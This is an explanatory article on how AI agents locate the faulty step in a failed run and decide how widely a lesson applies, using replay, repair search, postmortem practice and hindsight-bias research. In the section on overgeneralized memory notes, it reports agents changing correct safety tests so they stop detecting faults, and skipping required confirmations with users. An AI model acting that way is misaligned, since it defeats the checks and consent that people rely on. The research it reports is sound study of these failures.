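| 3. Call Ellery | 20 | 84–100% |
| 4. Send the confirmation | 20 | 84–100% |

Reading the settings in step 1 was harmless, even though replaying from there has a slightly larger effect than replaying from step 2. It helps only because the agent then also chooses the window again. Shah therefore names the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome, which he calls the point of commitment. In the example that is step 2, because every replay from step 3 onward fails.

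A single replay would be poor evidence. The agent repeats its mistake 35% of the time when it chooses the window again, and the replay then wrongly suggests that step 2 didn't cause the failure. The chance that three replays all fail this way is about 4%.

The 35% is also an estimate of how often the agent would repeat the mistake from the same position. At that rate, a note about New York time would prevent a bad file roughly every third night. If only one replay in twenty had failed, the original choice would have been a rare slip, and a note would prevent far fewer bad files.

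Having the agent decide a step again shows where the run went wrong, but it doesn't test a particular correction. Shah's system can also test one by forcing a chosen action at that step. It can also replace a tool's response, edit the message history, or switch to another model from that point on. If the agent forces the window to end at midnight in New York and all 20 replays produce a complete file, it has direct evidence that the correction works for that night's job.

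Live tools complicate the procedure. Suppose the failure was a 503 and the agent can call the real Ellery again. About 84% of the new calls would succeed, so under the rule the call would count as the point of commitment, even though the agent made the same call each time. The agent should therefore compare its actions as well as the outcomes. If the same action sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, the difference came from the tool, and the original failure may have been due to chance.

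### Dividing blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes, such as choosing the wrong window and skipping a row count that would have caught the error. Shah handles these with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The calculation starts with every step decided afresh, then restores the original actions one at a time and measures how much each one raises the chance of failure. These measurements are averaged over different orders of restoring the actions.

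Shah tested the method on a small artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides it again. If the agent decides both again, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Restoring one original mistake raises that probability to 0.3, and restoring both raises it to 1. Each mistake therefore adds 0.21 if restored first and 0.70 if restored second, an average of 0.455. Shah's estimates from repeated replays were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that played no part in the failure.

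The one-step method overcounts in this case. Replaying from the first step lowers the failure rate by 0.91, because the second step changes too. Replaying from the second step lowers it by 0.70. These add up to 1.61, well above the total of 0.91.

An agent can't tell from equal shares of blame whether it must fix one mistake or both. The expired password and the closed bucket also get half the blame each. If a failure needs both mistakes, correcting either one is enough, but if each mistake is sufficient alone, the agent must correct both. To tell these cases apart, it has to look at the results of the separate replays as well as the final shares.

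The computation required grows quickly with the length of the run. A run of ten steps has 1,024 combinations of original and re-decided steps, so Shah samples orders at random within a fixed budget. So far he has validated the method only on artificial runs with known causes, and his demonstrations use simulated tools. It is not yet known how well the method finds causes in long, real runs.

### Looking for the smallest repair

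*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) finds the responsible step by testing corrections. For each step of a failed run, the system gives a model the step, its context and feedback about the failure, and the model proposes three small edits. The system makes each edit, recomputes the rest of the run, and checks the outcome. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its edits turns failure into success. Among the edits that work, the system keeps the one that changes the fewest words, together with the original step.

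For the export, it might keep "end the window at midnight New York time" in place of "end the window at midnight". A pair like this is a good starting point for a lesson because it shows exactly what changed and doesn't alter the rest of the run.

Bonagiri and colleagues found such repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, on four benchmarks. The system executed the repaired runs only on the programming benchmark, where it fixed 201 of 488 failed runs. For the other 354 repairs, in arithmetic, web research and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the edit would have worked, which is closer to reading a transcript than to replaying a run.

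On the programming tasks, a simpler method that had the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, almost twice as many as the more complex method. It also changed more of the answer, so an agent learns less from it about what went wrong. An agent that only needs working code should still prefer the simpler method.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the edited step was at fault. The model proposing the edits is told that the run failed, so it can make a later step compensate for an earlier mistake. In the export, changing the window in step 3 would produce a complete file even though the bad choice came in step 2. And if the rest of the run is partly random, harmless steps will often be identified as the cause if the rule requires only one success in three tries. If an unchanged replay succeeds 30% of the time, three tries with edits that make no difference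 still have a 66% chance of producing at least one success.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

Every replay method assumes that the restored run matches the original up to the chosen step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark for agents that use tools. They continued each run with a fixed script so that a model's randomness would not affect the result. The tools failed at random on either 5% or 20% of calls.

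Five copies restored from the same snapshot and started with the same random seed agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. All the copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with each other could not reveal the error. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run.

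An agent that tried a new action from such a snapshot might credit the action with a success that came from a different set of tool failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone reporting a replay should also report a replay certificate, a measurement of how often restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been changed. They found no such certificate for any of the earlier methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

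These differences may have little practical effect in some settings. The final grade was the same in all 24 states because the script retried failed calls, and no one has yet measured how much the differences affect a model's later choices. But checking only the final grade would have missed the problem.

Replays often can't match exactly with hosted models, because their answers can vary even at the least random setting. The agent can then replay the run many times with the change and many times without it, and compare the failure rates. If the unchanged export fails in 8 of 20 replays and the corrected one fails in 7 of 20, the correction has no visible effect, even if the first replay with it succeeded.

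### When replay is impossible or no step stands out

An agent can't undo a refund or an email to try again, and outside conditions change between attempts. If the 503 came from a brief outage at 2 a.m., the outage may be over when the agent calls Ellery again at noon. If the agent replays the recorded response, it gets the same 503 every time, and it has no record of what Zanric would have returned that night.

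A diagnosis from the transcript is only a hypothesis. On the original Who&When, GPT-5.6 Luna named the wrong step in at least two thirds of runs, so a lesson based only on such a diagnosis would correct the wrong thing more often than not. The agent can narrow down the possible causes with little effort by making a harmless test call to Ellery or checking whether the suspected step also appears in successful runs. If it does, the step is unlikely to have caused the failure by itself, though it may have contributed.

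Even with replay, many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for the earliest database change that made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. Blaming its last action would do little to explain why it stopped, and a useful lesson would have to be about when to continue.

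*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses replays to measure how likely a run is to succeed from each point onward. A sharp drop in that likelihood points to one step. A gradual decline suggests that several small choices contributed, so a lesson about any one of them would overstate its importance. If the agent nearly always fails even when it restarts from step 1, better luck with its own choices would not have helped, and the cause may lie in its abilities, its instructions, the tools or the test.

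Faults in the test cause failures more often than one might expect. In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) audited 74 tasks that agents often failed on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. Hu found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks and confirmed that the agent was also at fault in only 35. For the other 39, the audit gave no support for a lesson about the agent's behaviour. Hu selected tasks with many failures, so these figures don't give the overall rate of defects.

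*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before blaming the agent. Access to the environment makes this easier. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run code and tests while investigating failed programming tasks agreed with human labels nearly as well as the human annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

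*CARE* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, applies replay to whole components. Where possible, it changes the model, the written instructions and the tools separately to see which change affects the failure. If it can't isolate the cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". This prevents the system from training a model to work around a broken tool. *AECG* (2026) similarly instructs its judges to consider rival explanations and lets them abstain. The judges must also check whether the agent followed a stored skill before blaming the skill. This check is needed because agents can ignore their own advice, as Reflexion's agent did with the mug and the lamp.

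An agent that answers "unknown" can still record details that would help it distinguish between the remaining explanations next time. After the missing sales, for example, it could save the exact window it sent to Ellery and the number of rows that came back. If sales went missing again, a correct window with a low row count would point to Ellery, while a window ending at 7 p.m. would point to the agent. Better records can make the faulty step much easier to identify. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each named the step where the fault began in 97.2% of cases when the full record was available.

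## Deciding how widely the lesson applies

Suppose the agent has found that evening sales were missing because it sent Ellery an end time of "midnight" without a time zone, and Ellery treated it as UTC. Twenty replays using midnight in New York confirmed the correction for that night's job, but they don't show whether the agent should specify a time zone only for this export, in every call to Ellery, or whenever it sends a time to any tool.

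### Five widths for one lesson

The agent could write any of these lessons from the same run. Each is wider than the one above it and needs more evidence.

| Width | Lesson | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This call, tonight | Run tonight's export again, ending at midnight New York time | None beyond the replays |
| This job | End the nightly sales export at midnight New York time | Settings showing that the job covers the same shops every night and counts days in New York time |
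| This tool | Include a time zone in every time sent to Ellery | Documentation, or a test call from another job, showing that Ellery reads all such times as UTC |
| Any tool that takes a time | Include a time zone in every time sent to any tool | Test calls to several other tools, some of which may reject a time zone |
| This kind of tool | Never trust export tools | Records from many export tools showing frequent failures even with correct input, and a better alternative |

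Even generalizing from one night to every night can go wrong. Midnight in New York is 5 a.m. UTC in January, so a lesson to "end the window at 5 a.m. UTC" would pass the same 20 replays. After the clocks change in March, the window would run an hour into the next day.

The run doesn't support the widest lesson, that the agent should stop trusting export tools, because Ellery exported exactly the window it received. An agent that drew this lesson would lose useful tools and could still send a time without a time zone to something else. A lesson limited to the sales export would be too narrow, because the agent would probably make the same mistake the first time it used Ellery to export refunds.

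### Keeping only what the explanation uses

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe a way to get a general rule from a single example. The learner uses its background knowledge to prove why the example turned out as it did. It then keeps only the features the proof depends on.

In one of their examples, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits on a blue end table, and the program has to learn when stacking is safe. Its background theory includes the rules that an object can safely go on a heavier one, that weight is volume times density, and that an end table weighs 5 unless stated otherwise. The proof has three steps:

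1. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.
2. The table weighs 5.
3. The box is lighter than the table, so stacking is safe.

The proof doesn't use the objects' colours or owners, so the program drops them. It then works back through the proof and replaces the box's particular numbers with the condition the proof requires. The resulting rule is that any object can go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

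The explanation for the missing sales is that the end time had no zone, Ellery reads such times as UTC, and the job counts its days in another time zone. It doesn't depend on the date or on the file containing sales. The method therefore supports the lesson that any time sent to Ellery should include the job's time zone. It doesn't support a lesson about Zanric, because the explanation contains no facts about how Zanric reads times.

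Most of this generalization comes from the background theory, so an error in the theory carries over into the rule. If an end table weighs only 0.05, the stacking rule still allows the heavier box to be put on it. In the export agent's case, Ellery may use UTC only because someone chose that default for this account. The lesson would then be wrong for an account set to Chicago time. The failed run could not reveal this error, because it would have looked the same whether Ellery always uses UTC or only this account does.

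Mitchell and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect a complete theory for most real tasks, but suggested that a weak theory can still help a learner judge which features are likely to matter. For example, a company's cash reserves may help explain a rise in its share price, while its president's middle initial probably doesn't. An agent can likewise use its general knowledge to discard irrelevant details, then test the remaining assumptions. Here, one test call from a second account would show whether the UTC default applies everywhere.

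### What must stay the same in a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) treat this problem more exactly in *External Validity*, a paper on causal inference. They define transportability as a "license to transfer causal effects" from an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. They draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark each place where the two populations might differ. Leaving a place unmarked means assuming that the mechanism there is the same in both. From the diagram, they can work out whether the experimental result, combined with observations of the new population, is enough to calculate the effect in that population.

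In an example from *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), two populations differ only in their mix of ages. The effect in the new population is then:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all age groups z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that someone carries out x, and the asterisk marks the new population. The effect within each age group comes from the original experiment, and the size of each group comes from the new population.

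The same formula can apply to an agent's lesson. Suppose an agent has learned to retry after a 503. A retry works 90% of the time if the service was overloaded and 10% if it was down for maintenance. In the region where the agent learned this, overload causes 80% of 503s, so retries work 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. In a region where overload causes only 30%, they should work 34% of the time. This calculation assumes that retries work equally well against each cause in both regions. If the second region's provider blocks clients that retry, the agent can't predict the success rate from the old results and has to test retries there.

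Pearl and Bareinboim also observe that researchers often list threats to a finding's generality but seldom state the assumptions under which it would hold, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. A stored lesson is better for being easy to criticize. A later agent can check "Ellery reads times without a zone as UTC on every account" with one call, but it can't test "be careful with time zones."

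### Writing the scope into the lesson

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) write each proposed lesson as a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier to measure that effect. Recording the source run and a near case, a similar situation in which the lesson should not apply, would also help the export agent.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The agent is about to send Ellery a time without a zone, for a job that counts days in local time |
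| Change | Add the job's time zone |
| Expected effect | The file includes sales up to closing time, and the row count matches the tills |
| Source run | Sales export, 14 January: one failure, then 20 complete files in 20 replays with the change |
| Near case | The web-traffic export also ends at "midnight", but it counts days in UTC, so New York time would be wrong |

The agent must be able to check the lesson's precondition before it acts. The precondition "when sales would go missing" describes the right cases but doesn't help the agent choose an end time. Citing the source run lets later readers see that the lesson rests on one failure and find the record. A good near case shares the obvious features of the original failure but differs in something the explanation depends on, so it can also be used to test the lesson.

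Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on similar tasks outside the lessons' scope. A model can also drop the conditions under which a lesson applies when it rewrites the lesson. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives examples of stored advice so general that it applies to any state.

The conditions may need to change as the agent uses the lesson. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) give each rule conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. After a team of agents uses a rule, the researchers' system reruns the task with only that rule, and separately with no rules. If the rule did harm outside its intended scope, the system can add an avoid condition without changing the rule itself. For example, a rule for repairing code may be sound for a bug in the program but wrong for a fault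 in the testing environment. If the rule did harm within its scope, a model looks for a fault in the rule, and the system tests any repair on earlier tasks.

The system narrows a rule's scope after one clear exception but widens it only after the rule has helped on several different tasks. This caution suits lessons from single failures. However, one misjudged exception could keep a sound rule out of use, because conditions for avoiding a rule accumulate and override conditions for using it. On three multi-agent frameworks, the full system's average score was 0.51 to 4.32 points higher than the best alternative's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conditions.

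### Why careful wording is not enough

An agent can overgeneralize when it writes a note or when it reads one. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues studied both in *The Memory Trap* (2026), using notes from ordinary work. In one experiment, a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor clean-up, such as deleting an old file, and the agent then wrote a note for later sessions. A model rated how much each note allowed, on a five-level scale from a single action on a single occasion to any action, even an irreversible one that harmed other people's interests. The model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

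In later high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary question to the user about 80% of the time with these notes and less than 1% of the time without them. When it had the original transcript instead of the notes, it skipped the question about a third of the time, which is a reason to keep the transcript available. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5 skipped the question only about 5% of the time with notes.

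Narrower wording helped surprisingly little. Notes at the lower levels of the scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes.

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with lessons about failing tests. Claude Sonnet 5 first correctly repaired an outdated test and wrote a note about it. It then faced correct tests that had caught faults in safeguards such as access checks. After just one repair session, in 54% of cases it changed the correct test so that the test no longer detected the fault. Without memory, it did this in 3% of cases.

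### Showing a lesson only when it is needed

The harness can also limit a lesson's scope by controlling when the agent sees it. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent lessons from past failures only when it runs into the same type of problem. Sentry monitors the agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated searches or claims that the agent's observations don't support. When it detects a problem, it labels the type of failure and retrieves up to five lessons with matching labels. It then checks the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

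One lesson for WebShop, a simulated online shop, is to change the search term if a query keeps returning the same irrelevant results. This helps an agent that is stuck but can distract one that isn't. In one run, an agent with recovery rules from Agentic Context Engineering always in its context found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of timing by collecting lessons on 50 tasks and testing them on 50 others, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. All three versions in the table could detect failures and prompt the agent to recover. Mind2Web Replay consists of recorded website tasks, and its score is the share of steps the agent completes.

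| Lessons the agent could see | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Matching lessons after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Matching lessons after a failure, plus all lessons all the time | 0.296 | 0.599 |

Showing the agent every lesson at all times cancelled 60% of the benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay. The trigger for showing a lesson also has to be selective. In another WebShop test, removing the check on whether the agent needed help lowered its reward to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no help.

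Sentry's trigger would not work for the missing sales, because the agent showed no sign of trouble and confirmed the export as complete. That lesson has to appear when the agent is about to send Ellery a time without a time zone, which ordinary code in the harness could detect.

### Leaving a retrieved lesson out

Two failures can look alike and still need different fixes. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes a coding agent that encountered a locked database and an outdated migration, which produced almost identical logs. The agent had to release a connection to fix the lock, but rerun a command to fix the migration. A search for similar past errors could easily retrieve the wrong fix.

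Iscan's controller can insert a retrieved memory, ask for feedback or use no memory. Its scoring gives 2 points for a memory that leads to a verified fix, −4 for a wrong one and 0.5 for correctly abstaining. Let p be the probability that the memory is right. Counting only these three scores, inserting it is better when

2p − 4(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 69%. If a wrong memory cost 1 point instead of 4, the threshold would be 43%. An agent should therefore demand a closer match before reusing a lesson that could delete data than before reusing one that adds a time zone.

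In a replay of 80 events, the controller inserted no wrong memories. When Iscan removed the controller's options to abstain or use no memory, wrong insertions rose to 17.5%. The replay used fixed labels and no live model, so it didn't measure how often wrong memories lead agents to make bad repairs. In a separate test of 56 cases, the controller abstained every time. Its threshold was clearly too strict for the 42.9% of cases in which it should have used a memory.

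### When a correct action becomes a precedent

An agent can overgeneralize within a session even if it has no stored lessons. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models queues of ten items, such as files to delete or refunds to approve. In one queue, the legal department had lifted the hold on an early file, so deleting it was correct. A later file looked similar but was still on hold. The comparison queue was identical except that the early file was ordinary.

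Correctly deleting the first file made models more likely to wrongly delete the second. The most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, avoided violations in 94.5% of runs after an ordinary item but only 47.1% after the look-alike. The rate fell in all 13 models tested, though the smallest drop was only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

The researchers then edited the session's history so that each model appeared to have skipped the look-alike instead of approving the action. The models became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect, so the models seem to have copied their earlier decision because the items were similar.

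Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. A prompt telling models to check the status worked in only one of two experiments. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that already knows the status could simply block a forbidden action. For the export agent, the harness could show each job's time zone beside its name. After correctly using New York time for the sales export, the agent would see "UTC" when it reached the web-traffic export.

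## How human postmortems handle a single event

Accident investigators and software engineers also have to learn from single failures, because waiting for a second crash or outage to confirm the cause would do too much harm. Their procedures require them to establish the facts before deciding what to change.

### Reviewing a software outage

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, its causes and the follow-up actions. Google's teams agree beforehand on which incidents require one, such as those involving data loss, downtime above a threshold, or a fault that monitoring missed. This way, the decision to look for a lesson doesn't depend on how shocking a particular failure was. The missing evening sales would meet two of these criteria, since data was lost and no check detected it. A single 503 might qualify only if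 the team counted the manual re-run as an emergency intervention.

Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage. News of a newly discovered Shakespeare sonnet increases traffic to a Shakespeare search engine 88-fold. Many users search for a word that isn't in any of the known works. Each of these searches leaks a little of a limited resource, and the servers fail for 66 minutes.

The engineers list what they saw and did, minute by minute. At 15:18 one of them finds signs of the leak in the logs and confirms it in the code. At 15:34 the team notices a tenfold error in its calculation of how many servers to add. The timeline includes this mistake, but the team doesn't list it as a cause of the outage.

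The team also separates the trigger, a sudden rise in traffic, from the root causes. Another new sonnet is unlikely to turn up, so a rule about sonnets would be of little use. But any search for an unknown word would still cause the leak, which nobody had noticed under normal traffic. The planned fixes include closing the leak and shedding excess requests when the servers are overloaded. In a footnote, Google warns that "knee-jerk" fixes are often too extreme or costly.

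Another heading, "Where we got lucky", is for near misses. In the example, a mailing list happened to have the text of the sonnet, so the team could quickly add it to the index. An agent that records only whether a run succeeded would lose this information.

A later Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes an incident in which engineers retried a failed job meant to take one rack of servers out of service. On the second attempt, the list of machines to erase was empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes, it erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. A rule against retrying failed jobs would have prevented this incident, but it would also have banned many harmless retries and left the fault in place. Google's engineers instead spent several weeks adding checks so that the job could safely run twice.

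In *Postmortem Action Items* (2017), Lunney, Lueder and Beyer warn that a team may overfit its solution to an incident if it considers that incident in isolation. They recommend first reading the postmortems of similar incidents, which seldom repeat exactly but often "rhyme". They also advise monitoring for problems that users would notice, because an alert for the exact signal that preceded the last failure helps only if that failure recurs in the same way. For the missing sales, an alert when the exported total doesn't match the tills would catch more faults than an alert for the word "midnight".

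Google's rules favour making changes, however. Lunney and colleagues require at least one high-priority action after every incident that users could see, and the later chapter calls a postmortem with no action items ineffective. This is reasonable after a large outage, because even an unlucky one shows that the system needs more protection. An agent that applied the same rule to every 503 would write a lesson each time, much as it does under ReasoningBank's failure instruction. An agent that adopts the rule should also adopt Google's triggers, which screen out many small failures before the rule applies.

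### Investigating an air accident

Air accident investigators follow an international standard, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. An investigation's only purpose under this standard is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. The final report presents factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, in that order. The facts include the history of the flight, the recorder data, the weather and the condition of the aircraft. The conclusions contain the findings and one or more causes or contributing factors.

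In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to change the rules for airlines, so it can accept a finding and still reject the proposed remedy as too broad or too costly.

An agent's notes often merge findings and recommendations. "Ellery read midnight as UTC" is a finding, and "include a time zone in every time sent to any tool" is a recommendation. If some tools turn out to reject time zones, the agent should withdraw the recommendation but keep the finding.

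The investigation of US Airways Flight 1549 shows how investigators can account for what people knew at the time. In January 2009 the aircraft hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB used a flight simulator to test whether the crew could have returned to the airport. Some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway. But these pilots knew in advance what would happen, whereas the real crew had to recognize the problem and weigh the options. When the investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for this, the attempt failed. The NTSB supported the captain's decision.

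### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Reviewers need such safeguards because of hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Participants read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Some also read that one particular outcome had happened, which was false for most of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

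In one version, people who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the outcome. Across 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome always raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

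The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, readers rated its relevance at 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Knowing that a run failed could similarly mislead a reviewer looking for the decisive step, because it makes some steps look more important than they did beforehand.

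In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The reported outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. They either didn't notice its influence or couldn't undo it.

Later work mostly supports the effect, but FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Instructions may help more than Fischhoff's second experiment suggests. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler found in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) that people lowered their estimates when asked for a foresight judgement after a hindsight one.

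Outcome bias is related to hindsight bias, which makes reviewers overestimate how predictable an outcome was, but it is a separate error. A reviewer with outcome bias thinks less of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know the probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, first tested this with 20 students and 15 medical decisions. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

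Seven of the eight students the researchers asked afterwards said outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, good luck made the worse decision maker look better. Students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for every red card. One deck was evenly split between red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the evenly split one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but it makes less sense after a red one. So the classmate who lost had decided better than the one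 who won. Among the 29 students who read about two losses, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose again, and 3 became more willing. Among the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

A single card is useful evidence about a deck's mix only if the mix isn't already known, as with the unknown deck. Ellery has a log of 240 runs, so its situation is close to drawing from the ordinary deck, whose mix is known, except that the odds may have changed overnight.

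### Hindsight in language models

Language models show hindsight effects too. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility. The models it tested, now several generations old, showed a much larger effect than people did. In a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, also cited by Nakayashiki, models shifted their judgements when they saw a patient's complete clinical timeline. Both studies measured judgements within a single session, so they don't show how much of the effect would end up in a stored lesson.

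A model can also know an outcome from its training. For example, a developer might give it economic data and ask it to make investment decisions as if it were September 2008. Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte* that models often used later knowledge in such tasks even when told the cutoff date. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests for the same problem and has profiled 15 models from seven vendors. This problem can affect historical tests, but it shouldn't affect a review of last night's export, because the result wasn't in the model's training data. The developer can hide that result by leaving it out of the prompt.

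### Getting more from one event

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz consider how organizations can learn from very rare events. They suggest observing more of each event, including how people made decisions as well as how it ended. They also suggest having people with different interests and viewpoints interpret it, since each may notice something the others miss.

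They also suggest treating the event as one of many that could have happened. An airline has few collisions to learn from but many near misses, and its staff can also imagine how a normal flight might have gone wrong. Agents can sometimes run the alternatives instead of imagining them, using counterfactual replay with simulated tools to see how often each outcome occurs.

Near misses can be ambiguous as well. March and colleagues point out that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both of danger and that the safeguards work. If Ellery returns a 503 and an automatic retry succeeds, the agent could take this as an early sign of a fault or as proof that retries are enough. The agent can't tell which is right from one near miss, but it might be able to from a record of how often retries are needed.

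March and colleagues also distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation and having a correct one. A shared interpretation helps people act together, but it can be wrong. Likewise, an agent that turns an unclear failure into one confident note may be recording a wrong explanation.

### Evidence that reviews help

The best evidence comes from debriefs, in which people discuss a task or exercise soon after finishing it. In a 2013 meta-analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% over control groups, an effect size of 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed person did better than about 75% of the control group. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings.

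These studies measured later performance, not whether each lesson was true. A debrief can help overall even if some of its lessons are false, as long as the true ones help more than the false ones hurt. Performance may also improve because people get feedback and time to think, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that an agent would benefit from writing more notes.

The evidence for full incident investigations is weaker. Google reports that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but offers no comparison with similar teams that didn't write them. Three years after the disk erasure, a similar incident did much less damage, which Google credits to the earlier fixes. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

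Hospitals use root cause analysis to trace incidents to their underlying causes. *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) describes the trouble they have had with it. The name encourages investigators to look for one cause when there are usually several. The quality of investigations varies, and many end in weak remedies, such as reminding staff to follow a policy. Hospitals also tend to analyse each incident separately, so they can miss patterns.

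A commentary printed with the reprint of Fischhoff's paper makes the more basic objection that investigators have to reconstruct how an error happened to eliminate its causes, and hindsight can make one chain of causes look inevitable. The commentator would rather identify the conditions that make work risky and help staff see them. But this requires judging what was noticeable at the time, which hindsight can also distort.

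Defenders of root cause analysis have tried to repair it. In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation published *RCA²*, short for root cause analysis and actions. It ranks remedies by strength. Training and new policies count as weak, software changes as intermediate, and physical changes or controls that block the error as strong. It also recommends that hospitals choose which incidents to investigate by the risk they reveal, not only by the harm they happened to cause. England's health service went further in 2022 and dropped its requirement for a root cause analysis of every serious incident. Hospitals can now investigate fewer incidents in more depth and study similar ones together. These reforms address many of the practical complaints, but inferring causes from one case remains difficult.

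### Which practices an agent can copy

An agent can use a stricter version of the rule about judging people by what they knew. Fischhoff's students couldn't forget the outcome, but a fresh session of a model need never learn it:

1. The harness cuts the record just before the decision under review.
2. A fresh session reads the shortened record, chooses an action and estimates the chance that each option will fail.
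3. The harness reveals the real decision and outcome only after saving these answers.

If the fresh session also chooses Ellery and estimates a one-in-six chance of failure, the 503 is no reason to criticize the choice. The harness should also request reviews of some successful runs. If it requests them only after failures, the session can infer the outcome from the request. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports benefits from a related kind of blinding, but doesn't establish that the procedure above would improve an agent's stored lessons.

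Blinding prevents the outcome from influencing the review, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. A fresh session could make the same time-zone mistake and approve the original choice. Someone still has to compare the decision with Ellery's documentation or test it in a replay.

Developers can also test a reviewer for hindsight bias by changing only the outcome of the case. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used this design with groups of doctors. They discussed the same patient's care with an ending of suicide, homicide or no incident. If a reviewer approves of an agent's choice when an export succeeds but condemns it when the export fails, the agent's lessons will depend on luck.

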